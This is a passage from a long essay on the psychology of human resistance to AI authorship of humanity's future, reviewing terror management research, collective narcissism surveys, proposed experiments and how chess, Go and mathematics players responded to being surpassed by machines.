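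Psychologists have some evidence on whether consoling oneself in this way makes people give up. In 2012 Julia Becker argued that social creativity can undermine collective action, because members of a disadvantaged group who feel better about themselves have less reason to fight for change. If she is right, people who console themselves with humanity's warmth might resist losing control less. But in a laboratory experiment, Cha, Baek and colleagues (*Combating Identity Threat of Machine*, 2019) found that when machines threatened human identity, people who affirmed other human traits did better on intellectual tasks. Taking pride in those other traits apparently helped them keep trying at the kind of task where they felt threatened by machines.

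Authorship also differs from the traits in these experiments because it is a power. People who decide that governing was never important may lose their say in everything else, including the conditions under which people can go on loving each other and making jokes, whereas they lose nothing more by deciding the same about arithmetic, which calculators already do better. Anyone who notices this has a reason to hold on to authorship, and the hockey players had no such reason to hold on to their claim to skill.

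### An experiment that would separate rank from power

In one possible experiment, groups of ten people divide a shared sum of real money among local projects over several rounds, each with help from an AI system. Half the groups learn that the system outscores every human on a broad test of intelligence, and the others learn that it scores below most adults but is good at budgets. All of them see the same evidence that its past budgets turned out well, so that the more intelligent system doesn't also seem the safer choice.

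The researcher would also vary what the system may do. In half the groups in each set, it recommends a budget and the members vote on it. In the other half, it sets the budget and nobody can overrule it. After a few rounds, each person votes in private on whether to give up part of their own payment to remove the system and let the group decide alone. This would measure refusal by whether people will give up money, whereas most existing experiments rely on stated attitudes.

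If people care about rank, more of them should pay to remove the brilliant system than the dull one, whereas if they care about self-government, they should pay to remove either system when it decides for them. If 10% voted to remove each adviser, 50% the dull decision-maker and 52% the brilliant one, concern for rank would explain almost none of the refusal. If 75% voted to remove the brilliant decision-maker instead, the wounded-pride explanation would have serious support, provided that people weren't just more afraid of what a brilliant system might do.

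Two additions would help to rule out other explanations. Some groups should have a panel of brilliant human outsiders in place of the AI, a comparison that Grundke's experiments lacked. If people rejected the outsiders just as often, pride in being human would be an unlikely reason for their refusal. Other groups should first write about human qualities they admire and think machines lack, to restore any pride the AI had hurt. If wounded pride caused the refusal, fewer of these people should pay to take the decision back.

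## Experiments on fear of death and the defence of human uniqueness

Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced in 1986, uses fear of death to connect a person's self-love to the standing of humanity, a link that Freud left out. It holds that people cope with knowing they will die by believing that their lives have lasting significance, and for many that belief depends on human beings being special. If the theory is right, wounded pride may be a symptom of that fear, and a person who resists AI authorship may be fending off the thought of dying.

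Psychologists have tested the theory in more than 600 studies. Most use a procedure called mortality salience, in which the researcher reminds some participants of their own death and checks whether their attitudes change. The results have replicated poorly in larger studies, though they once looked very reliable.

### From fear of death to pride in being human

In *The effects of caregiving robots on mortality salience with the elderly*, Gruber (2020) traces the theory to the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that all animals, including people, want to survive, but only people know they will die. He thought people could not live normally with the resulting fear unless something protected them from it.

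According to the theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death with a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs that makes life seem orderly, meaningful and permanent. A worldview may promise literal immortality in an afterlife, and it may also offer symbolic immortality through a culture that will outlast its members. To share in either, people must feel that they meet the worldview's standards, and the theory defines self-esteem as this feeling. Anything that discredits the worldview or lowers self-esteem therefore weakens the protection.

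People respond to conscious thoughts of death in fairly rational ways, such as thinking about something else or telling themselves that the young hardly ever die. According to the theory, the thoughts then leave consciousness but remain easy to bring to mind, and people defend themselves indirectly by becoming fonder of those who share their worldview and harsher towards those who criticise it. Researchers therefore usually wait between reminding participants of death and asking about their attitudes.

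Goldenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues (2001), in *I am not an animal*, suggest that having an animal body is threatening because it reminds people that they are vulnerable to death. Having a soul, or a civilisation that will remember them, seems to offer people an escape from death that other animals lack. People who have just thought about death should therefore be keener to hear that humans are different from animals.

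The theory's predictions about machines are less clear. A computer doesn't age or rot, and engineers can copy its software, so someone who fears death might even find it comforting to resemble one. But a machine that reasons and writes could undermine a worldview in which those abilities make human life significant. In that case, the threat to human distinctiveness would also make people less secure about death. This argument doesn't depend on the body, so good evidence that fear of death makes people distance themselves from animals would not show that it makes them distance themselves from AI.

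### The essay on human uniqueness

Goldenberg and colleagues found in one study that reminders of death made people more disgusted by animals and by human bodily products. In another, people read an essay that described humans as either distinct from animals or similar to them. Those who had thought about death rated the essay that described humans as distinct much more highly than those who had thought about something else unpleasant.

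The difference was 1.13 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who had thought about death liked the essay better than about 87% of the comparison group. Psychologists rarely find effects this large. But the two conditions had only about 20 people in total, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 2.07, or from a negligible effect to a very large one. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A study this small can therefore produce a significant result only when the measured effect is large, even if the true effect is small.

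Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique*, repeated the essay experiment with 128 psychology students in Barcelona. One group wrote about the emotions aroused by the thought of their own death, and about what would happen to them as they died. The other group answered similar questions about dental pain. Everyone then completed a mood questionnaire, which provided the delay, and read a Spanish translation of the essay on human uniqueness. They rated the essay and its supposed author, a student, on six nine-point scales.

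The students who had written about death gave the essay an average rating of 5.84, and those who had written about dental pain gave it 5.67. The difference is 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval −0.26 to 0.44), which means that the average student in the death group liked the essay better than about 54% of the dental group, where 50% would mean no difference. The true effects that fit the data reasonably well range from a small one in the opposite direction to the one predicted, to a moderate one in the predicted direction. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that reminders of death do nothing, but it does rule out an effect anywhere near 1.13.

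Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues also calculated how strongly their data favoured no effect. The data were about 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was roughly the original size. When they instead compared no effect with a range of effect sizes, with small effects assumed to be more likely than large ones, the ratio fell to 2.6, which is weak evidence.

Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about human uniqueness, or fear death less. The researchers couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the Spanish students' ratings of the essay closely matched those of the original American comparison group, which averaged 5.80. Thinking about death hardly changed the Spanish students' ratings.

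Other evidence about how people respond to their similarity to animals is also shaky. The Psychologist describes six studies by researchers who believe that seeing oneself as similar to other animals is linked to anxiety about death, and that people manage this anxiety through creativity. Some of the results were mixed, and the researchers relied heavily on marginally significant ones.

### Death reminders in larger studies

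One failed replication could be due to chance, but the wider evidence also looks weaker than it once did. In 2010 Brian Burke and his colleagues combined 277 mortality salience studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and responding as the theory predicts. They found no sign that researchers had published mainly their successes. When Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, they found a suspicious number of results that only just reached statistical significance. Correcting for selective publication reduced the average correlation to 0.22.

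The largest direct test was *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), which collected data from 2,220 people in 21 laboratories in the United States. It repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who imagined their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised America over one who criticised it. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts in the theory had approved, while others designed their own. Klein and colleagues could not reproduce the effect under any conditions. The analysis published in 2022 used about 1,550 people from 17 laboratories, according to Lakens (2022), and estimated an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

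Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer than the 40 people per condition that the project's published plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found a significant effect. The original researchers had also advised that the effect might appear only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who identified strongly with America.

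Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tested this reply by analysing the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Only two favoured an effect, both by less than two to one. Under the rules Chatard and his co-authors preferred, the estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 standard deviations and were always compatible with zero. The strictest version kept only 225 people, about a tenth of the total, which is too few to settle the question. An effect in some groups therefore remains possible, but the reply gives little reason to believe in one.

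A related defence is that reminders of death strengthen whichever social norm people have in mind, so a study can fail if it brings the wrong norm to mind. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects* combines 64 results on this idea and finds a small-to-medium effect. But the estimates shrink after correction for selective reporting, and several become statistically indistinguishable from zero.

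Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested whether reminders of death increased patriotism among 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online. They found no increase in either sample. The reminders also did not strengthen the Americans' identification with their own group, which is a closer parallel to attachment to humanity than patriotism is.

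The reminders of death may be too weak. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death makes thoughts of death come to mind more easily, using more than 3,400 students in 11 countries. Some of the students completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than those who had written about dental pain. The effect was small, and it was strongest without a delay, which contradicts the theory's claim that people at first suppress thoughts of death. Rife and colleagues did not test whether these thoughts made anyone defend a worldview.

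*Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, using several methods to correct for selective publication. These methods often gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies probably detected real effects, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise future researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18, follow expert guidance on procedure and recruit about 200 people for each condition, compared with an average of around 28 in past studies.

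A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.37 standard deviations. This difference is inside the interval from the Barcelona experiment, which had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is well outside the interval from Many Labs 4, but that project measured patriotism, not belief in human uniqueness.

In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack draws a much harsher conclusion from Chen and colleagues' data. He estimates that, counting unpublished failures, only about 11% of all tests would have produced a significant result, with an interval from 5% to 21%. Chance alone produces 5%, so he argues that the data cannot rule out that every significant result is a false positive. He accepts that they don't prove this either. Fifteen results are too strong for chance or selective reporting to explain, though he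 notes that mistakes or fraud could explain them.

Schimmack is right that the number of studies shows very little if researchers mostly published the ones that worked. His argument doesn't rule out a small effect, of around 0.18, in some circumstances. But if the effect appears only when experts supervise the procedure, or only among strongly patriotic Americans, it is a poor explanation of why large majorities of the public want humans to stay in charge. A defender of the theory could answer that a serious illness or a parent's funeral is a far stronger reminder of death than a writing exercise. That may be true, but then the experiments provide no evidence for the theory's account of everyday life.

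### An android's head and a caregiving robot

Long before the failed replications, the robotics researcher MacDorman (2005) used the theory in *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* to explain why very humanlike robots unsettle people. He suspected that they look like corpses and so remind people of death. He recruited 63 volunteers from an online gaming site. About half saw a picture of an android's head that engineers had switched off and detached from its body, leaving its eyes sunken and turned upwards. The others saw a picture of a young woman.

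After neutral pictures and memory questions, the volunteers judged two political candidates and two foreign students, one who praised the volunteer's country and one who criticised it. Earlier studies had suggested that people reminded of death prefer charismatic leaders and those who praise their country. In the android group, 22 of 31 people would vote for the student who praised their country, compared with 16 of 32 in the other group. The charismatic candidate won 12 votes in the android group and 8 in the other. No single question gave a clear result, but the combined result was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

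The volunteers also completed word puzzles. Those who had seen the android chose more words connected with eeriness, such as "creepy" and "weird", but the increase in words about death was not statistically significant. This counts against MacDorman's explanation that the android worked by bringing death to mind. He also assumed that people's preference for charismatic leaders or for foreigners who flatter them is a sign of thoughts about death, which the later replications make doubtful.

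Even if MacDorman's explanation is right, it concerns a machine that looked dead. One woman he interviewed afterwards said the image reminded her of death, while another thought the robot couldn't look dead because it had never been alive. Nobody in the experiment learned that the android was intelligent or might take over any human role. A language model has no face, so it cannot disturb people in this way.

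Gruber pointed out that MacDorman's volunteers might have feared being replaced by robots, and tested a robot that didn't look human. Older people living in institutions watched a video of either a caregiving robot or a human caregiver. Gruber expected the robot to make death more prominent in their minds, partly because close relationships are thought to protect people from fear of death and a robot might not provide one. The groups did not differ significantly in their anxiety about death or in how easily thoughts of death came to mind. This null result, from an undergraduate thesis, can't exclude a small effect, but the video was closer to real life than a picture of a severed head, since people may have to decide whether to let robots look after them.

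### What fear of death would predict about AI authorship

Researchers have published a great deal on attitudes to AI since 2023, but none appears to have reminded people of death and then asked whether AI should make decisions for humanity. The nearest work concerns shopping. *Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations* (2024) argues that thoughts of death make products with human features more attractive, because these products ease the anxiety those thoughts produce. If this is correct, fear of death could draw people towards humanlike machines instead of making them defend human uniqueness.

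The best case for linking fear of death to the refusal of AI authorship rests on symbolic immortality. People who hope to live on through their laws, their books or their country need later generations to carry these things forward. If AI systems set humanity's course, they might preserve none of them, or preserve them only as a museum does. A person who found this unbearable might refuse AI authorship, partly from fear of death, however well AI would govern.

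But fear of death could also make AI authorship more appealing. Some people hope that advanced AI will cure ageing, and a reminder of death might make them more willing to give it whatever power it needs. The theory also predicts that people will defend the worldview they already hold. After thinking about death, someone who puts their faith in technological progress should become more favourable to AI, while someone who believes that God gave dominion to humanity should become more hostile. Reminders of death would then polarise opinion without making refusal more common overall. To detect this, researchers would have to record people's worldviews before reminding them of death. They would also have to separate the defence of a worldview from the fear that AI might kill everyone, which a reminder of death could easily bring to mind.

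Fear of death might also explain part of the wish for self-government, independently of pride. PsyPost's *Self-determination buffers against death anxiety and enhances well-being* describes research by Kenneth Vail and Dylan Horner, who found that a sense of autonomy over their own lives helps people cope with knowing they will die. People might therefore want to keep control because it makes death easier to bear, even if they don't care about outranking anyone. But Vail and Horner studied control over one's own life, and people could keep much of that under an AI government that let them choose their own work, friends and beliefs.

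## Surveys on group pride, attachment to humanity and attitudes to AI

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of attachment to a group. People high in collective narcissism believe their group is exceptional and resent others for not recognising it. People with secure identification like belonging to the group and don't need it to be superior or admired. Either kind could make someone want humans to stay in charge. If that wish comes mainly from collective narcissism, the wounded-pride explanation is right, and the pride looks defective. The wish is closer to ordinary loyalty if it comes from secure identification.

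No published survey appears to have measured both kinds of attachment to humanity along with people's willingness to let AI decide humanity's future. Researchers have mostly studied pride in nations, attachment to humanity and worries about AI separately.

### How to measure resentful pride

Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues introduced the standard questionnaire on collective narcissism in *Collective Narcissism and its Social Consequences* (2009). They took statements from tests of individual narcissism and replaced the self with the group. For example, a statement about demanding due respect for oneself became "I insist upon my group getting the respect that is due to it". In late 2005 they asked 263 students at an American university to rate 23 such statements about their nation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

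The final questionnaire has nine statements, including "My group deserves special treatment", "It really makes me angry when others criticize my group", and one that not many people seem to understand the group's importance. The researchers dropped "My group is extraordinary" because experts thought it too similar to ordinary national pride. Resentment at a lack of recognition is therefore central to the measure. Golec de Zavala, the psychologist who led this work, writes in *Authoritarians and "revolutionaries in reverse"* (2024) that collective narcissists care more about recognition of their group's superiority than about whether it excels at anything.

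Wanting recognition for a group also differs from liking hierarchy. In a Mexican sample of about 200 people, those higher in collective narcissism were somewhat more likely to regard the American border wall as an insult (a correlation of 0.18) and to favour boycotting American companies (0.20). People who preferred some groups to rank above others were less likely to do either (-0.22 and -0.14). The two attitudes could lead to opposite views of AI authorship, even though a critic might call both status-seeking. Someone who resents slights would hate having a superior AI at the top, while someone who thinks the strongest should rule might accept it.

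### Separating narcissism from attachment

People who demand recognition for their nation usually also like belonging to it. Among the American students, the correlation between collective narcissism and national identification was 0.49. To separate the two, researchers put both into one equation, which estimates what each predicts among people who score the same on the other.

Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and Bilewicz (2013), in *The Paradox of In-Group Love*, used this method in five surveys. In the largest, 974 Polish adults said whether they would accept members of seven minorities, including Germans, Jews and Ukrainians, as co-workers, neighbours or relatives by marriage. Collective narcissism had a correlation of 0.27 with rejecting them, while identification with Poland had almost none (-0.04). Narcissism and identification had a correlation of 0.33 with each other. Those three figures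 are enough to calculate how strongly each predicts rejection when the other stays constant:

- Narcissism: (0.27 + 0.04 × 0.33) ÷ (1 - 0.33²) ≈ 0.32
- Identification: (-0.04 - 0.27 × 0.33) ÷ (1 - 0.33²) ≈ -0.14

Among Poles who were equally narcissistic about their country, those who identified more with it were less hostile to minorities. The raw correlation did not show this because many people who identified strongly with Poland were also narcissistic about it. All five surveys showed the same pattern, including one about British students' feelings towards rival universities. The effects were modest. In the large Polish survey, identification and narcissism together explained less than a tenth of the variation in hostility.

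In *Superficial in-group love?*, Marchlewska, Cichocka and colleagues also looked at reactions to criticism, using a representative 2014 survey of 1,007 Polish adults. They asked participants about recent films showing Poles mistreating Jews during and after the Second World War, including whether such films were "malignant anti-Polish propaganda". They also asked whether participants would leave Poland for good if they could earn much more elsewhere in the European Union, and how they felt about Ukrainians.

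The figures below show roughly how far answers moved on a seven-point scale for each extra point of narcissism or attachment.

| Answer | Narcissism alone | Narcissism, at equal attachment | Attachment alone | Attachment, at equal narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to the critical films | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Willingness to leave Poland for higher pay | -0.26 | 0.38 | -0.92 | -1.26 |
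| Positive attitude to Ukrainians | -0.01 | -0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Attached people seemed hostile to the films only because many of them were also narcissistic. Among people who were equally narcissistic, attachment made almost no difference to how they reacted to the criticism, and those who were more attached felt warmer towards Ukrainians.

The question about emigration is the closest to AI authorship, because it offers people a better life in return for giving up their place in the group. When narcissism and attachment were each controlled for the other, more narcissistic Poles were more willing to accept, and more attached Poles were much less willing. If attachment to humanity works the same way, people with wounded pride might be quite ready to trade human authorship for prosperity, and refusal would come mainly from people with a secure attachment, which is the opposite of what the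 wounded-pride explanation predicts. But the result comes from a single question, and emigrants leave behind a nation that still governs itself, whereas a handover to AI would change everyone's position.

The method also has a weakness because it statistically compares people with equal collective narcissism but different levels of attachment, and few real people may combine strong attachment with low narcissism. The two had a correlation of 0.60 in this survey, so strongly attached Poles tended to be narcissistic too.

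Once Marchlewska and colleagues separated attachment to Poland from narcissism about it, they found that people who felt in control of their own lives were slightly more attached and slightly less narcissistic. In earlier experiments by Cichocka and others, people who remembered events they couldn't control became more narcissistic about their group. We saw that reading about capable robots can make people feel less in control, so AI might make people more narcissistic about humanity. Their wounded pride would then be partly a result of losing control, rather than the original reason they minded losing it.

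### Attachment to humanity as a whole

The usual measure of attachment to humanity is the Identification With All Humanity Scale. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) developed it in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* from the idea that fully mature people care deeply about everyone. Respondents answer nine questions about people in their community, their country and the whole world. For example, they rate how much they identify with each group, defined as feeling part of it, loving it and being concerned for it. No question covers whether humanity is better than anything else or whether anyone fails to appreciate it. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* connects this attitude with people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust, who often shared a sense of "belonging to one human family".

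People outside rich Western countries also feel attached to humanity. *Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,807 people in 45 countries and found fairly small differences between them, with the highest scores in India, South Africa and Ghana. If this attachment made people refuse AI authorship, we would expect somewhat more refusal in those three countries, other things being equal.

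Attachment to humanity may not have a single effect on attitudes to AI. *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity* finds that the Identification With All Humanity scale measures two things, caring about people and feeling that one belongs to the human group. Two people could therefore get the same high score and want different things from AI. One who cares intensely about strangers might want AI in charge if it would cure their diseases, as supporters of handover argue. Another with a strong sense of "we humans" might want people to go on deciding together even if progress were slower.

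Surveys in China, beginning in 2020, suggest that people with more experience of AI feel more attached to humanity. Among 806 adults, those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind relative to China (a correlation of 0.30). In a separate sample of 981, the link was weaker but remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, time abroad and the belief that AI would replace almost all jobs. Using AI products that required little understanding was not associated with stronger identification. The researchers think that people who understand AI come to see it as an outside group approaching human ability, which makes them more aware of being human.

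These surveys can't show that experience with AI caused the attachment. Participants reported both at about the same time, so people who already felt close to all humanity may have been more eager to try new technology. Working in an international company could also encourage both. More than a quarter of each sample had studied an AI-related subject, which makes them unusual. The score is also ambiguous, because the researchers calculated it by subtracting identification with Chinese people from identification with humanity. A person who had only come to identify less with Chinese people would therefore seem more attached to humanity. The researchers also didn't ask whether AI should make decisions for everyone, and people with a lot of experience of AI might trust it more.

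### Who refuses to recognise humanity?

Football fans can resent rival fans for failing to recognise their group, and nationalists can resent foreigners for the same reason, but it is less clear whom people could resent for failing to recognise humanity.

People can be narcissistic about large, unorganised groups. Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos (2019), in *Collective Narcissism*, list studies of religions, professions, football teams and even an invented nation in a role-playing game. *Us Versus Them* (2026) extends the idea to generations, which have no leaders or membership lists but still have other generations to resent. In its first study, of 402 people, generational narcissism went with dehumanising both older and younger generations.

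AI is the most obvious outsider for humanity, since it can hold a conversation and comment on human achievements. However, chatbots are usually polite about humanity and sometimes flatter it. It is humans who belittle humanity, such as executives who compare our future with that of pets. Resenting them would be more like a patriot's anger at disloyal compatriots. An insult from a human can still hurt, but the remedy might be to take power from those executives, which needn't involve rejecting AI.

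People might resent the blurring of the line between themselves and machines even if nobody insults them. In experiments reported in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, people became more narcissistic about their group when others mistook it for a historical rival. A writer whose readers keep mistaking her essays for ChatGPT's might feel something similar. The effect may be weaker with AI, though, because it has no long history of rivalry with humanity.

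People also differ in whether they treat AI as an outsider. *Beyond Overlap* introduces a scale for how far people include AI in their idea of themselves. Identifying with AI went with feeling less threatened by it only among people who scored relatively high on this scale. Among the lowest scorers, it went with feeling more threatened. The scale measures closeness to AI, not narcissism about humanity. No published scale appears to measure collective narcissism with humanity as the group and AI as the outsider.

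Replacing "my group" with "humanity" in the existing questionnaire would not work well. Most people would agree that humanity deserves special treatment, if only because they think a child matters more than a laptop. An aid worker might agree that she will never be satisfied until humanity gets all it deserves. Two of the nine statements raise a further problem. Respondents are asked whether they wish other groups would recognise their group's authority more quickly, and whether the world would be much better if their group had a major say in it. When the groups are humanity and AI, agreeing with either statement is very close to agreeing that humans should stay in charge. A researcher who used these statements to predict refusal of AI authorship would therefore partly be measuring the same attitude twice.

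Better survey statements would express resentment without mentioning power. For example, people could be asked whether they agree that "It makes me angry when someone praises an AI's poem above a human one" or that "AI's admirers never give humanity enough credit." A safety engineer who wants humans to keep the off switch could disagree with both.

### What people say worries them

The polls described earlier show that most Americans want to keep AI under human control, but they provide less evidence about why. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey by the website Clearer Thinking that provides more evidence about their reasons. In October 2025, the survey asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

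One of the 16 concerns was ceding more and more control to AI, which the survey described as leaving people with "less agency and less control over decision-making and the future". The top three concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI against other people. Ceding control ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. This is only weak evidence that people mind losing control more than being outclassed, because the gaps between concerns in the middle of the list were small. The survey also described superintelligence as hypothetical and possibly harmful, so its low rank may mean that people thought it unlikely. None of the concerns was about humanity's status or dignity, so nobody could choose wounded pride even if they felt it.

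People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others. A single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. Someone who worries about ceding control may therefore worry about everything to do with AI, including low-quality videos. If people who are narcissistic about humanity were found to worry more about ceding control, researchers would have to check that they don't just worry more in general.

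Among participants, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. This is consistent with attachment to a larger group, but also with the common belief that other people are more vulnerable than oneself.

Religious belief may be another reason for negative attitudes to AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,021 Chileans and another survey of 411 religious Americans. In both, more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. The American survey covered three possible links between religiosity and these attitudes: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and an aversion to playing God.

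The belief that humans are made in God's image comes closest to pride in the species, since it gives humans a special rank. But believers hold that this rank comes from God, so a machine that is better at mathematics can't take it away. People who object to playing God are accusing AI's makers of too much pride, which would be an odd complaint if it came from their own wounded pride in humanity.

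The Clearer Thinking survey didn't find that religiosity predicted overall concern about AI, although spirituality did slightly. The two overlap and the analysis included both at once, so some of spirituality's apparent effect may be due to religiosity. Religiosity, spirituality, age, sex and politics were each at most weakly related to worry about ceding control.

### Fear that may come from pride

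People's stated reasons are evidence about their motives, but they can't prove that pride is absent. Few people would tell a pollster that they are vain about their species. Collective narcissism could also produce sincere fear. Golec de Zavala argues that collective narcissists exaggerate threats to their group, and so regard their hostility as self-defence. Among the American students, collective narcissism correlated at 0.40 with seeing foreign threats to the country, and this perception of threat accounted for a small part of the link between collective narcissism and support for military action. Someone who is narcissistic about humanity might likewise be sincere in saying that AI is dangerous.

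Even so, people who might have a hidden motive do not necessarily have one. Many people fear AI because they have heard its makers warn that it could kill everyone, and they can take that warning seriously without any pride being involved. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links saying "we" rather than "I" to perceiving a greater threat from AI, but pride may not explain the link. The word "we" might bring humanity's honour to mind, or it might remind people how many others AI could harm.

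### Measuring pride, danger and refusal together

To find out which attitude explains why people refuse AI authorship of the future, a survey would have to measure resentful pride in humanity, secure attachment to humanity, perceived danger and refusal in the same people. It should also ask how much they value having a say in collective decisions and how much they worry about AI in general.

Half the participants, chosen at random, would read about a very capable AI whose safety is uncertain. The rest would read that the same AI has passed every safety test, that the public owns it and that nobody will lose their livelihood. Everyone would then say whether the AI should have the final word on their country's laws and long-term aims, assuming it would decide better than people. They would also answer the same question about a permanent panel of the country's wisest citizens, whom nobody could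 vote out.

| Explanation | Who refuses AI most | What happens when the AI is safe | What those people say about the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded pride | People high in resentful pride, at equal attachment | Refusal falls little | They object less, since its members are human |
| Secure attachment | People high in attachment, at equal resentful pride | Refusal falls little | They object less, unless they also want a say |
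| Fear of harm | People who see the most danger | Refusal falls sharply | They object less, if they think it safe |
| Self-government | People who most value having a say | Refusal falls little | They refuse it too |

More than one of these patterns could appear at once. For instance, resentful pride might explain a tenth of the refusal that remains in the safe case, and the value people place on having a say might explain half.

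The survey would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. If resentful pride and attachment overlap as much for humanity as they did for Poland, separating their effects would raise that to roughly 1,200, and comparing the safe and unsafe versions would take more.

If pride makes people see more danger, comparing only people who see equal danger would hide some of pride's influence. If real danger makes people both defensive about humanity and unwilling to hand over power, ignoring danger would exaggerate pride's influence. Assigning the safe and unsafe versions at random helps, provided researchers also check whether participants believed the assurances. Proud people might refuse to believe them, and so might people with good reason to distrust AI companies.

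Even a clear link between resentful pride and refusal in the safe case wouldn't show which came first. People who already oppose AI authorship might become touchy about humanity's reputation, as campaigners often do about their cause. Surveying the same people again a year later would help to show whether resentful pride leads to opposition or follows from it.

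## What happened where people had already lost first place

Machines have overtaken the best people at chess, Go and much of mathematics. People in these fields had something real to lose, unlike most participants in the experiments. They could try to stop the machines, change what they valued about the activity, or carry on much as before.

### Chess after 1997

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. *Newsweek* had advertised the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Kasparov took the defeat badly. He suspected that a human player had helped Deep Blue in the second game, asked to see the machine's records and demanded a rematch, which IBM refused. Twenty years later, in his book *Deep Thinking*, he concluded that IBM hadn't cheated.

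Kasparov's response to losing to Deep Blue in 1997 does look like wounded pride. He disputed the result, which is one of the defences that social identity theory predicts. But he had a personal title to lose, whereas club players already ranked behind thousands of people before a computer was added to the list. If people minded the loss on humanity's behalf, club players should have been upset too.

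People kept playing chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Chess.com, a website that opened in 2007, had 100 million registered members by December 2022 and about 200 million in 2025. Some of those accounts are duplicates or abandoned, the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many of the newcomers, and no comparable count exists from 1997. The figures therefore don't show that computers made chess more popular, but many people clearly still play it. In 1998 Kasparov helped launch a form of chess in which each player may consult a computer, and he remained the world's top-rated player until he retired in 2005.

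Some observers changed their minds about what chess showed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought". Klowden and Tao note that people largely abandoned chess as a test of intelligence once programs could win by mechanically searching through possible moves. Pride needn't explain the change, since Deep Blue played superb chess but could do little else.

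Players did exclude the machines from human competition, and organisers ban anyone who consults one during a game. That rule is weak evidence of wounded pride, since marathon organisers don't allow bicycles either, and runners aren't ashamed of being slower than one.

### Go after 2016

Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo by four games to one. After his third defeat, he said that he had lost, not humankind. But Cha and colleagues found that his defeat threatened people's view of humanity as rational. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

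Lee Sedol gave loss of rank as a reason for stopping more plainly than anyone else in these cases. Being the best Go player in the world is a positional good, and he had lost it to AlphaGo. But he was talking about his own place at the top, not humanity's. He had fallen out with South Korea's Go association in 2016, which may have made leaving easier. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game, and that people had lost much of their awe at creativity and originality since AI arrived. He didn't try to stop the machines, and he chose to play one in his farewell match.

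Most Go professionals carried on and learned from the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a program stronger than any human to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Professionals made significantly better moves after AI overtook them. They also more often played moves that nobody had tried, and those moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before. Early invasions of the corner, which teachers had long discouraged, became routine.

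An AI did the scoring, so players could have scored better partly by memorising what such programs recommend. Even so, people who found it unbearable to rank below a machine are unlikely to have spent years studying with one. But Shin and colleagues' data cover only professionals, and would no longer include anyone who had given up in despair. Go has also not had a boom like the one in chess. In 2024 Myongji University in South Korea decided to close its department of Go studies, citing the shrinking number of players among its reasons. The game was already losing young players in South Korea before AlphaGo.

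### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians lost first place within a few months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. It was short enough to post in a tweet, according to Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* (2026).

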